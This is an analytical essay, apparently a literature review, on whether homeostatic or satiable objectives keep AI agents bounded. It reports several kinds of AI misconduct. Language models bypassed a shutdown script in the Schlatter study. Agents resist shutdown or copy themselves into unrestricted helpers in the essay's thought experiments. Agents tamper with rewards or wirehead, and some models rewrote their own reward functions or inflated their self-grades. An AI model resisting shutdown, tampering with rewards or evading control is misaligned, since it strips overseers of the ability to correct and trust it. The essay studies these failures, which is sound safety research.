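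*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The user describes a set of acceptable outcomes, such as 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each. At every step the agent works out which expected totals are still achievable and keeps its aim within them, without combining the quantities into one score. The method needs a reliable model of the world, though, and the SatisfIA project also assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand. This assumption rules out a single large neural network that learns how to make decisions, which is the kind of system Pihlakas hopes to train.

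The apple market shows how these designs differ. Suppose someone wants 3 apples, and the agent can buy one pack, buy two packs, or toss a coin to decide between two packs and none. Suppose also that of 100 shoppers, 95 buy one pack, 5 buy two, and nobody tosses a coin. The maximizer and the quantilizer score a plan by the number of apples.

| Agent | One pack | Coin toss | Two packs |
|---|---|---|---|
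| Maximizer | Never | Never | Always |
| Satisficer, expecting at least 3 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Quantilizer, using the top 10% | Half the time | Never | Half the time |
| Aspiration-based, expecting exactly 3 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Squared deviation from 3 | Always | Never | Never |

The quantilizer buys two packs ten times as often as the shoppers do, the most Taylor's bound allows. Only the squared rule favors getting exactly 3 apples, since it scores both the coin toss and the two packs at −9. But it doesn't limit how the agent searches or what else the agent does to make sure it gets 3.

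All these designs assume that developers can decide what an agent aims at. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers the possibility that training gives an AI some preferences that nobody intended. It proposes that developers satisfy those preferences if doing so takes few resources, so that evading the developers' control is no longer the AI's best way to get what it wants. Developers would still try first to prevent unintended preferences.

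## The case that a bounded target does not bound the agent

Pihlakas expects an agent to stop once it has enough. A thermostat does this, but it cannot consider whether its reading is right, whether a window might break next week or whether someone is about to unplug it. An agent that plans ahead can consider all of these. Critics of satiable objectives argue that such an agent still has plenty to do when every quantity is on target, and that some of it could be dangerous. Their arguments concern the best plan under a given score. A separate problem is that training may fail to produce that plan, and Metoyer found agents doing much worse than their bounded reward called for.

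### Making sure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version of the argument that an agent with a bounded goal may never stop acting on it. A reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, give the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, because it may have miscounted or have a false memory of making them. Bostrom worries that the agent will keep turning resources that people need into equipment for checking.

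Yudkowsky's lecture slides *AI Alignment* (2016) make the same point with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its score can't exceed 1, but it picks the action with the highest expected score, so it will choose a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron over a 99.9% chance.

How far the robot goes depends on what the extra certainty costs. Suppose that it can buy protection, such as spare buckets, a second sensor or a guard, and that with x units of it

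chance of success = 1 − 0.01 ÷ (1 + x)

With no protection, the robot fails 1 time in 100. One unit of protection halves that risk, and each further unit helps less than the one before. The robot keeps buying units until the next one would cost more than it adds to the expected score.

| Cost per unit | Periods the protection lasts | Units bought | Chance of failure in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
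| 0.0001 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 999 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | Falls toward zero |

The last row is the case that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the third row is a bigger problem for Pihlakas. A robot that fills a cauldron once can settle for 9 units. A robot that scores a point for each of 10,000 periods in which the cauldron is full acquires over a hundred times as many. An agent usually has to hold a set point for a long time, so certainty is more valuable to it than it would be for a single task.

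The squared rule has a similar effect. If someone steals all 100 of an agent's paperclips, its score falls by 100², or 10,000 points, while the cauldron robot would lose only 1. At a cost of 0.0001 per unit of protection, that agent would also buy 999 units, even for a single period. Protection is worth as much as the loss it prevents, and the squared rule doesn't limit losses.

There is some reason to expect this pull toward certainty in agents generally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to study what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. This bias is much weaker than a drive to seize every resource on Earth, and the table shows how large the difference is.

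Pihlakas replies that any sensible agent has more than one objective, and that whatever the robot uses to guard the cauldron is unavailable for the others. Suppose the robot also has a target for its stock of electricity, and each unit of protection reduces that stock by 0.01. The penalty for x units is (0.01x)², and the robot chooses only 3 units. If the shortage lasts as long as the protection, the penalty grows along with the benefit, and the robot still chooses 3 units after 10,000 periods.

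This reply is good as far as it goes, but the robot can get around it by buying or generating more electricity to bring the stock back to its target. The robot then gives up only whatever it used to get the new electricity in exchange for the protection. A target for a stock limits how much the robot keeps, but not how much it uses over the years.

The reply also covers only the resources on the robot's list. Yudkowsky compares the robot's score with what a person would want from it, which includes −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if it's funny, "and a whole lot more". The robot gives no weight to anything missing from its own list. With a general penalty for changing the world, the designer wouldn't have to write the whole list, but Yudkowsky's slides show that such a penalty is hard to define. If it counts how many things the robot affects, it becomes useless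 once the robot learns that every particle's gravity pulls on every other, because any action then counts as affecting everything. If it measures how much the outcome differs from what would have happened without the robot, a robot that cured someone's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway.

The target itself can give an agent some reason to limit its efforts. A commenter under a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent with modest aims might avoid trying to take over the world, since the attempt would arouse opposition and could end in its defeat. In the model above, if each unit of protection carried a one-in-a-million risk that people would step in and empty the cauldron, the robot would stop at 99 units. This works only as long as people can win, and the risk per unit shrinks as the agent gets more capable or better at hiding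 what it is doing.

Pihlakas also points out that an order for 100 paperclips rarely means keeping 100 paperclips in a bin forever. Once somebody collects them, the agent has nothing left to guard. This is sensible, and it moves the agent from the third row of the table to the first. But it does so by turning the goal into a task that ends, and a target for body temperature or battery charge has no such end.

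SatisfIA, the project on aspiration-based agents, addresses this more directly with a method that can make the probability of an acceptable outcome equal a chosen figure. An agent told to fill the cauldron with a probability of 99% would reject a plan that reaches 99.99%, because that plan also misses the target. The researchers recognize that the choice of means still matters. Choosing at random between the two most extreme actions at every step would usually avoid an extreme total, but each action would still be extreme, so their algorithm looks for intermediate actions.

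### Handing the work to something less easily satisfied

A mild agent might also remove its own mildness. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a satisficer that aims for an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, so a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. A maximizer with the same abilities would make at least as many paperclips on average, unless others punished it for being a maximizer. The satisficer could therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, and for a program that can edit its own code, this may be the easiest way.

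A commenter described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. Because a satisficer would accept the 9, she can expect only 8.5 before the toss, whereas a maximizer would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss. Another commenter noted that she wouldn't need to if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but then she would already be choosing as a maximizer does.

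None of this applies directly to Pihlakas's squared rule. With a target of exactly 9, Sally would take the 9 and not want a tenth. One of Armstrong's critics made a similar point about an agent that scores 1 for having between 8 and 11 paperclips, and would therefore refuse to become something that made more. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded score. Both points hold for Pihlakas's agent, which doesn't want more paperclips but does look for the best-scoring plan. It therefore has nothing to gain from becoming a maximizer of the same score, but it could gain from a helper that is more skilled or less reluctant to work.

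A commenter under the 2025 post by Pihlakas and Three Laws imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin just to be slightly more certain that the paperclips were safe. But it could rent a server, copy its own code there without the laziness, and leave the copy to build the fortress. The commenter compared this to someone in debt who can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job and decides to take Adderall. Giving the AI other objectives doesn't obviously help, because it can pursue those while its copy builds the fortress.

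In the cauldron model, each unit of protection carries an effort penalty of 0.0001. If the robot adds 9 units itself, it ends up with 0.999 − 0.0009, or 0.9981. A helper with no effort penalty can raise the chance of success almost to 1, so building one is worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is less than about 0.0019, the same as for 19 units of protection. That seems feasible for a program that can copy itself.

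Pihlakas accepted that this could happen, but argued that helpers use resources and that the main agent is responsible for whatever they do. A properly built helper would also respect the main agent's other targets and understand that building more walls brings diminishing returns. Nor does homeostasis make an agent lazy, since it can work hard to reach a target and still treat overshooting as harmful. Pihlakas claimed only that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs.

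The remark about laziness is the most useful of these. A penalty on the agent's own effort disappears when somebody else does the work, but a target for the state of the world still applies. If the agent wants the town's reservoir at a certain level, a helper that drains it moves it off target, so the agent has a reason to build a careful helper or none at all. In the cauldron model, if the robot counts the units the helper uses as its own, the helper's best plan uses the same 9 units, and building it is a waste.

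Responsibility is a weaker answer. Pihlakas notes that, legally, nobody should produce helpers that run amok, but the law affects what an agent does only if breaking it lowers the agent's score. The agent also has to predict what its helper will do, including after the job is finished. Another of Armstrong's commenters thought the real danger was that a satisfied agent would leave behind a resource-gathering helper that nobody had told to stop. A helper can also increase the danger even if it is as moderate as its maker. If it is better at the work, protection becomes easier, and the robot moves from 9 units to 99.

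Pihlakas describes the claim that homeostasis is necessary as an intuition. Taylor's quantilizers are a counterexample of sorts, since their guarantee needs no set point. The claim that homeostasis is not sufficient is harder to dispute, and accepting it means granting most of what the commenter argued.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that training could produce a moderate agent that stayed moderate. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", because a lazy AI wouldn't object to curing its own laziness if that took little enough effort. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because they are less profitable. In a longer piece, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine an international project that penalizes an AI in training whenever it goes to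 more trouble than a problem requires. They predict that this would be a superficial fix, and that it would fail as the AI became capable enough to, say, cure cancer. They argue that planning to push the world in some direction takes a simpler structure than planning to push it by just the right amount and never build anything that pushes harder.

This is a forecast, and they offer no experiment to support it. The thermostat is a mild counterexample, since it only pushes by the right amount, although it does no planning. Their arithmetic point is more persuasive: "the sum of an unsatisfied preference and a satisfied preference is unsatisfied". Once an agent with nine satiable objectives and one open-ended one has the nine on target, it will put all its spare effort into the tenth. Pihlakas hopes that bounded objectives will compete with the open-ended one for the agent's effort, and they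 do while they are unmet. But a squared penalty is almost flat near its target, so the agent can push each of the nine slightly off target while adding very little penalty.

### What being switched off is worth

Pihlakas and Three Laws also claim that a homeostatic agent will tolerate interruption. Whether it does depends on how the designer scores the time after the agent is switched off, which the set point alone doesn't determine.

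Suppose an agent manages a stock that is 2 units below its target and can close the gap by 1 unit per step. Ten steps remain. If the agent is switched off, the stock drifts 1 unit further from the target each step. The table gives the total undiscounted score under four rules for this agent and for one that starts on target and can stay there.

| Scoring rule | 2 short: stay on | 2 short: go off | On target: stay on | On target: go off |
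|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap counts against the agent each step until it goes off | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gap counts against the agent each step, on or off | −1 | −645 | 0 | −385 |
| Reward for each fall in the squared gap until it goes off | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As the first rule, but going off pays whatever staying on would have | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the hungry agent prefers to be switched off because that ends the penalties fastest. The agent on target is indifferent, but even a small drain on its stock changes that. If the stock falls by 1 unit each step before the agent can refill it, as a body's stocks do, the agent loses 10 points by staying on and none by switching off.

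Under the second rule the agent resists being switched off, and being on target hardly reduces its incentive to resist, because it would still lose 385 points. Most people would probably write this rule for an AI that looks after something important, such as a power station, which needs to stay in range whether or not its controller is running.

The third rule, Keramati and Gutkin's reward, comes closest to what Pihlakas and Three Laws aim for, because the agent resists while it has an unmet need and becomes indifferent once the need is met. The same indifference led Yoshida and Man's well-fed Possessor to let its Partner starve, even though that ended the run.

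Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed a general version of the difference between the rules. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. They defined death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, and proved that a maximizer treats it exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. A version of the agent that already knows how its environment works avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks out such an action if they are always negative.

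Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best. Here, moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, because the reward for death stays at 0. The squared rule's best score is 0, so by default it produces a suicidal agent. If a designer added a bonus of 1 point a step to the first rule in the table, the hungry agent would get 9 points for staying on and would resist shutdown, even though its target was the same. No fixed bonus makes the agent indifferent in every situation, since the amount that balances a small gap is wrong for a large one.

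Martin and colleagues also found that when AIXI has to learn about its surroundings, each risk it survives makes it more confident that the risk wasn't real, because it can never observe its own death. By the same reasoning, an agent that has survived many attempts to switch it off might decide that the switch does nothing.

They suggest that a wish to be off could serve as a tripwire, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops a similar proposal. The AI's primary goal would be to be shut down, and it would pursue a secondary goal for as long as it failed at the first. Alternatively, its operators could promise to shut it down once it had done a good job. A weak AI would do the job, while a dangerously strong one would switch itself off. But being off is also a satiable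 objective, so the earlier arguments apply to it. The paper warns that the AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stayed off.

Yudkowsky's slides show what goes wrong when a designer tries to add an off switch to the cauldron robot. Suppose that the robot scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the button, and 1 for suspending itself if somebody has. It will then care about the button. If it can fill the cauldron 99% of the time and suspend itself 99.9% of the time, it gains 0.009 by getting someone to press it. If suspending itself were the harder task, it would try to keep people away from the button. (Yudkowsky's slide has the inequality pointing one way and the comment beneath it pointing the other, but the problem arises in both directions.)

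One fix, called utility indifference, is to adjust the score for the pressed button until the two expected scores are equal, which here means subtracting 0.009. The fourth rule in the table works in much the same way. The agent no longer tries to influence the button, but it doesn't protect the button either. It behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to avoid disconnecting it by accident, and it may build helpers that have no off switch.

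The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent must lack some preferences if it is to leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) imposes a related requirement, that an agent's preferences between outcomes and its preferences between being on and off should be independent of each other.

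Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to have this kind of neutrality in small grid worlds where they collect coins. The agents have preferences only between futures of the same length. In Thorstad's example, an episode lasts two moves, or five if the agent steps on a button that delays its shutdown. The trained agent picks each length about half the time and collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that it still picks the shorter episode about half the time however many coins the longer one offers, so the loss in performance has no limit.

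Set points don't make an agent neutral about being switched off, but they can limit how much it would lose by being neutral, because an agent with a satiable objective gains nothing from extra time once it has reached its target. Under the third rule in the table, an agent that tossed a coin between staying on and going off would lose 2 points on average, and could never lose more than its current drive.

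Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard a problem as these results suggest. A dog may want to eat something foul but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running might prefer to stop when a person asks, because the request is evidence that something is about to go wrong. This would provide the tolerance Pihlakas wants without requiring indifference. But the agent would have to care what people want, and a target for food or paperclips doesn't make it care.

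Pihlakas and Three Laws would add an objective such as "be agreeable", and its effect would depend on how they scored it. Suppose an agent under the second rule also loses 1,000 points for refusing a request to shut down. It loses 645 points by complying and 1,001 by refusing, so it complies. But if it can keep the request from arriving, it loses only 1 point. However large the penalty for disobedience is, it gives the agent a reason to avoid hearing the order, so the objective would have to cover avoidance as well.

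Thorstad also describes a little evidence from real systems. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, a task with a definite end. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 bypassed the script and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. So a bounded task doesn't by itself make a model accept shutdown. The results don't support much more than that, since researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down, or why. The models may have been confused about which instruction took priority.

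### When a satiable objective does limit the agent

In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares describes a kind of goal, called a "Task", that would avoid most of these problems. A Task is limited in space, in time, in how completely the agent can fulfil it and in how much effort that takes. The agent's subroutines have to be Tasks too, since a planner with a modest goal can still contain a component that tries to acquire as much memory as it can. A set point limits how completely the agent can fulfil its goal, but not the space, time or effort involved.

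Suppose a cauldron robot has all of these limits. It must fill the cauldron by noon with at least a 99.9% chance of success, using the plan that needs the fewest units of protection, including any that a helper uses and any that the robot replaces afterwards. This robot buys only 9 units, even if they are free, and after noon it has nothing left to protect. The rule about fewest units is essential because without it, a plan with a million units or a tireless helper would also be good enough.

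Before noon, the robot still has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't fill cauldrons while it is off. Removing that reason takes a separate rule that makes the robot neutral about being switched off, and another that makes it keep the switch working. Designers would also have to get these rules into a system that learns its behaviour from training.

Even then, the robot's 99.9% refers to what it can measure. If it can make the sensor read "full" using fewer than 9 units, the acceptable plan that uses the fewest units may leave the cauldron empty.

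## Experiments in which an agent can reset its own needs

Metoyer tested a similar shortcut in agents that learn by trial and error, giving them an action that directly resets their needs. The agents' homeostatic reward had a ceiling, and the policy that earned the most reward still involved doing the task. Almost none of the agents learned that policy.

### A key, a door and a reset

The agents had to solve two small puzzles from MiniGrid, a standard set of grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In both puzzles, it has seven actions and sees only a 7-by-7 patch of squares in front of it. The reward for success falls from 1 point toward 0.1 as the agent takes longer, and failure earns nothing.

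An agent that starts by acting at random rarely gets this reward, so Metoyer added a homeostatic one. The agent has needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need runs from 0 to 1, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little at each step. A view that the agent has not yet seen lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking something up sets the grasp need to 0, and opening or closing a door sets the open need to 0. In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key and opening the locked door count. The drive is the sum of the three squared needs, so it starts at 0.75, and the reward is the fall in drive. Picking up the key straight away would give a reward of about 0.25.

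The seventh action normally does nothing in either puzzle. In some runs, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero, which gives the agent a reward equal to its whole current drive. AI researchers call this wireheading, where an agent raises its reward by changing the signal behind it instead of doing what the designer meant that signal to track.

All the agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that makes only small changes to the policy at a time. Each run trained a new agent for about 2 million steps, and Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of training. The table includes normalization, an optional part of PPO. PPO estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and normalization rescales those estimates within each small batch of experience.

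| Puzzle | Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents with needs solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. The homeostatic reward with a reset was also worse than no homeostatic reward. With normalization on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs (at the slower growth rate) raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well cut it to 1. In KeyCorridor, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in all 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved none. The comparison is uninformative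 for DoorKey with normalization off, because the task reward alone also failed every time.

Most episodes with DoorKey agents that had a reset lasted until the time limit. The agents picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes, depending on the setting, but got through the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low, with an average drive between 0.018 and 0.043. Their choices were close to random, even at the end of training.

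The evidence that these agents learned to press the reset is therefore weak. A random policy would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed less often than that at the slower growth rate (6% and 10% of steps) and more often at the faster rate (27% and 19%). Metoyer says that PPO failed to learn the task and that the rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

### The best policy still does the task

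These results are notable because pressing the reset isn't the best way to earn reward. The total relief in an episode can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75, with or without the reset. Pressing at the first step collects all of it, and later presses only recover what the agent has lost since. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 in the 16 steps after a press. The agent loses 0.03 in reward over those steps, and the next press returns the same 0.03.

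The agent can therefore earn at most 0.75 in an episode where it fails the task. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. If the agent presses once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, the median length of the shortest solution in DoorKey, reaching the goal adds about 0.82, for a total of about 1.57.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle by finding the shortest solution and replaying it with the needs running. At every growth rate used with the reset, the best solving route on each layout earned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. When the needs in DoorKey grew by 1/20 per step, a rate Metoyer used only without the reset, they climbed so quickly that the shortest route did not exceed the cap of 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once along the route was enough to exceed the cap on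 all of them.

Metoyer did these checks after the experiments and treated the whole grid as visible. The agent sees only a patch of it, so the checks don't show the best policy for an agent with that view. But agents with the same view learned to solve both puzzles when they had no reset, so the puzzles were within their abilities.

On a smaller 7-by-5 grid, without the explore need, Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly. Under that policy, the agent presses the reset once if its needs grow by 1/160 per step and twice if they grow by 1/40, and it reaches the goal in 12 or 13 steps. The presses add only 0.012 and 0.048 to its total, respectively, because the key and the door would have relieved the same needs a few steps later.

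Pihlakas argued that bounded objectives lower the stakes, and here the bound did remove any reason to abandon the task. But that argument is about the best plan, which these agents never found.

### Why learning may have failed

Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. A random policy presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so its needs stay low and it probably collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The remaining learning signal comes mostly from the timing of the presses, because each press is rewarded immediately and the agent rarely reaches the goal. Normalization may make this worse by scaling everything in a batch to the size of those small, frequent rewards.

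The training records fit this account. Half of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset first reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, and only one never reached it. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed in the end, only 7 had begun to master the task before getting worse. The other 70 reached the goal by chance and learned little from it. Metoyer can't isolate the effect of normalization, because agents trained on the task reward alone also failed without it.

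The reward formula suggests another cause. The needs helped agents that had no reset because picking up the key and opening the door each earned a reward of about 0.25, which guided them toward the goal. An agent that presses the reset once every 16 steps, as the slow-growth agents with normalization did, typically has a grasp need of about 0.1 when it reaches the key, so picking it up earns only about 0.01. The reset therefore removes most of this guidance. Another of Metoyer's experiments suggests that most of the needs' benefit came from these rewards. Agents with only the explore need solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster, compared with 17 of 20 for agents with an ordinary bonus for new views.

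The presses must also have interfered with learning from the task reward. Losing the hints by itself should have left the agents no worse off than with the task reward alone, which was enough in all 20 KeyCorridor runs.

Charging for each press solved the problem, at least in DoorKey with normalization on and slow-growing needs.

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
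|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for a press exceeds 0.0114. The agents failed at a penalty of 0.01 and succeeded at 0.1, so incentives seem to have mattered. However, Metoyer tested nothing between those two values, and the threshold in the real puzzle may be higher because the small grid leaves out the explore need. The agents with the 0.1 penalty also learned more slowly than agents with no reset, and 7 of the 20 still pressed at least once per episode.

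### Farming

An agent can also exploit a need by repeating a rewarded act, without changing the signal directly. In DoorKey, it can drop the key and pick it up again each time the grasp need returns. Metoyer calls this farming and studied it in agents that could not reset their needs directly.

Farming yields no net reward, just as an agent gains nothing by getting hungrier in order to eat. Picking up the key again only returns the reward that the agent lost while its grasp need grew, while the other two needs keep growing. Among agents whose needs grew by 1/20 per step, those that farmed kept the grasp need low but let the open need reach its maximum and the explore need nearly reach it. Their total homeostatic reward was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

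They farmed anyway, and more of them did so when the needs grew faster. With normalization on, none of the DoorKey agents farmed at growth rates up to 1/80, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. With normalization off, Metoyer trained 100 agents on the capped reward, and none of them farmed.

The ceiling mattered here. Metoyer also trained 20 agents, with normalization off, on a fixed bonus that they could collect repeatedly. All 20 exploited it, picking up objects about 297 times per episode and collecting about 77 points of bonus.

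In KeyCorridor, every agent solved the puzzle, and none was still farming at the end of training, at any growth rate. Agents did farm earlier in training, and at the fastest growth rate they typically peaked at about 28 key pickups per episode, compared with about 6 for agents trained on the task reward alone. KeyCorridor is the easier of the two puzzles for these agents, so they may have found the goal often enough to stop farming, but Metoyer didn't test that.

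### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer pre-registered predictions for each round of the main experiments and reported the result of every one. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed, including one that farming would depend on a single number computed from the growth rate, the discount factor and the bonus size. Under that hypothesis, lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have cut the number of farmers to 2 or fewer out of 10, but 7 farmed, the same as before.

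Another possible explanation was that agents farm because they form the habit before they first find the goal. If so, starting agents in the same room as the goal early in training should have cut the number that farmed to at most 4 of 20. Instead, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.

Metoyer also expected needs that keep growing to speed up learning, but agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, Metoyer predicted that about 3 of 20 agents would solve DoorKey, but all 20 did. Metoyer also expected 12 of 20 agents to farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate, but none did. These failed predictions make it hard to trust any simple account of when a learner will adopt an exploit, including Metoyer's, which is untested.

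The experiments cover two small grids, one learning algorithm and one basic reward design. The agents in the reset runs kept acting almost at random, and PPO has a setting that rewards randomness, which Metoyer never varied. A different value might change the result. The reset was also always available and carried no penalty unless Metoyer added one, which is rarely true of a real system's reward signal. A flaw in the code also caused it to miss door openings during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the puzzle, and Metoyer can't say how much this affected learning.

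The records of when Metoyer fixed the predictions are self-reported, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came before the results.

### Earlier agents that fed their own reward

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. In a 2011 thought experiment, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an AI with a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations. They showed that agents that maximize reward will choose to use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box a precise analogy for the rat's electrode.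 Metoyer uses the comparison with animals only as motivation. Relieving hunger usually serves the body, but an intervention that relieves it directly can do so without serving the body.

Most later work on AI dealt with cases where the exploit really is the best way to earn reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) described agents as "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". Everitt and colleagues later distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. In one of their examples, an agent earns points for bringing diamonds to a goal area and loses points for bringing rocks. If it can tamper with the reward function by stepping on a square that changes the value of a rock from −1 to +1, its best policy is to do so and collect both diamonds and rocks. If it sticks pictures of diamonds over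 its camera, it tampers with the input. Metoyer's reset is also input tampering, since it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input and leaves the function unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues suggest preventing the first type by having the agent judge its plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to change that function. They suggest preventing the second by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. Both remedies address bad incentives, but the incentive in Metoyer's puzzles was already small, worth 0.012 for a press at the slower growth rate, and the learner still failed.

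In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested tampering by neural-network agents that collect apples in a three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks on the floor encoded the agent's reward, and the agent could push the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth an average of 1.0 points, compared with 14.8 for an agent that couldn't tamper with its reward. But the experiment had no cap like Metoyer's, and the researchers put the tampering agent's apparent rewards at roughly 300 times the normal scale.

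The remedy was to have a supervisor score an action that the agent had considered, chosen independently of the one it took. An agent that pushes the blocks then gets no special credit for doing so, because the inflated score goes to whatever action the supervisor is scoring. The best version cut tampering to 6% of episodes, the same as for the agent with the secure reward, and its agent collected 13.7 points.

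An earlier experiment looks more like Metoyer's, because its agents also seem to have got stuck. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "drug" to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The drug gave more reward than ordinary food but made the snake grow much faster, making the rest of the game harder. They based the design on neuroscientist David Redish's 2004 model of cocaine addiction, in which cocaine causes a surge of dopamine that learning can never cancel out, so the brain keeps raising the value of whatever leads to the drug.

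The agents ate slightly more of the drug than of the food, but the difference was not significant. They scored worse than agents in a game where the drug did nothing, and the researchers suspected that the agents had settled into a mediocre policy. The researchers also derived a condition that would guarantee addiction, and mistakenly wrote that one of their experiments met it. On their 8-by-8 grid, the drug's reward would have had to be more than 55 times that of food, but it was 6 times.

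Language models can also inflate their own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, a model writing summaries soon received about 0.95 out of 1 while its actual score stayed near 0.05. When the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside score, it overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when its grade was the reward. A model rewarded by its own grade can always get the highest reward by giving itself the top grade, so it is maximizing correctly when it does.

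Evidence that models would tamper without such an open invitation is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, but in less than 1% of cases. The review judges the evidence only "weakly plausible", partly because the conditions were artificial.

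### A reward found by search

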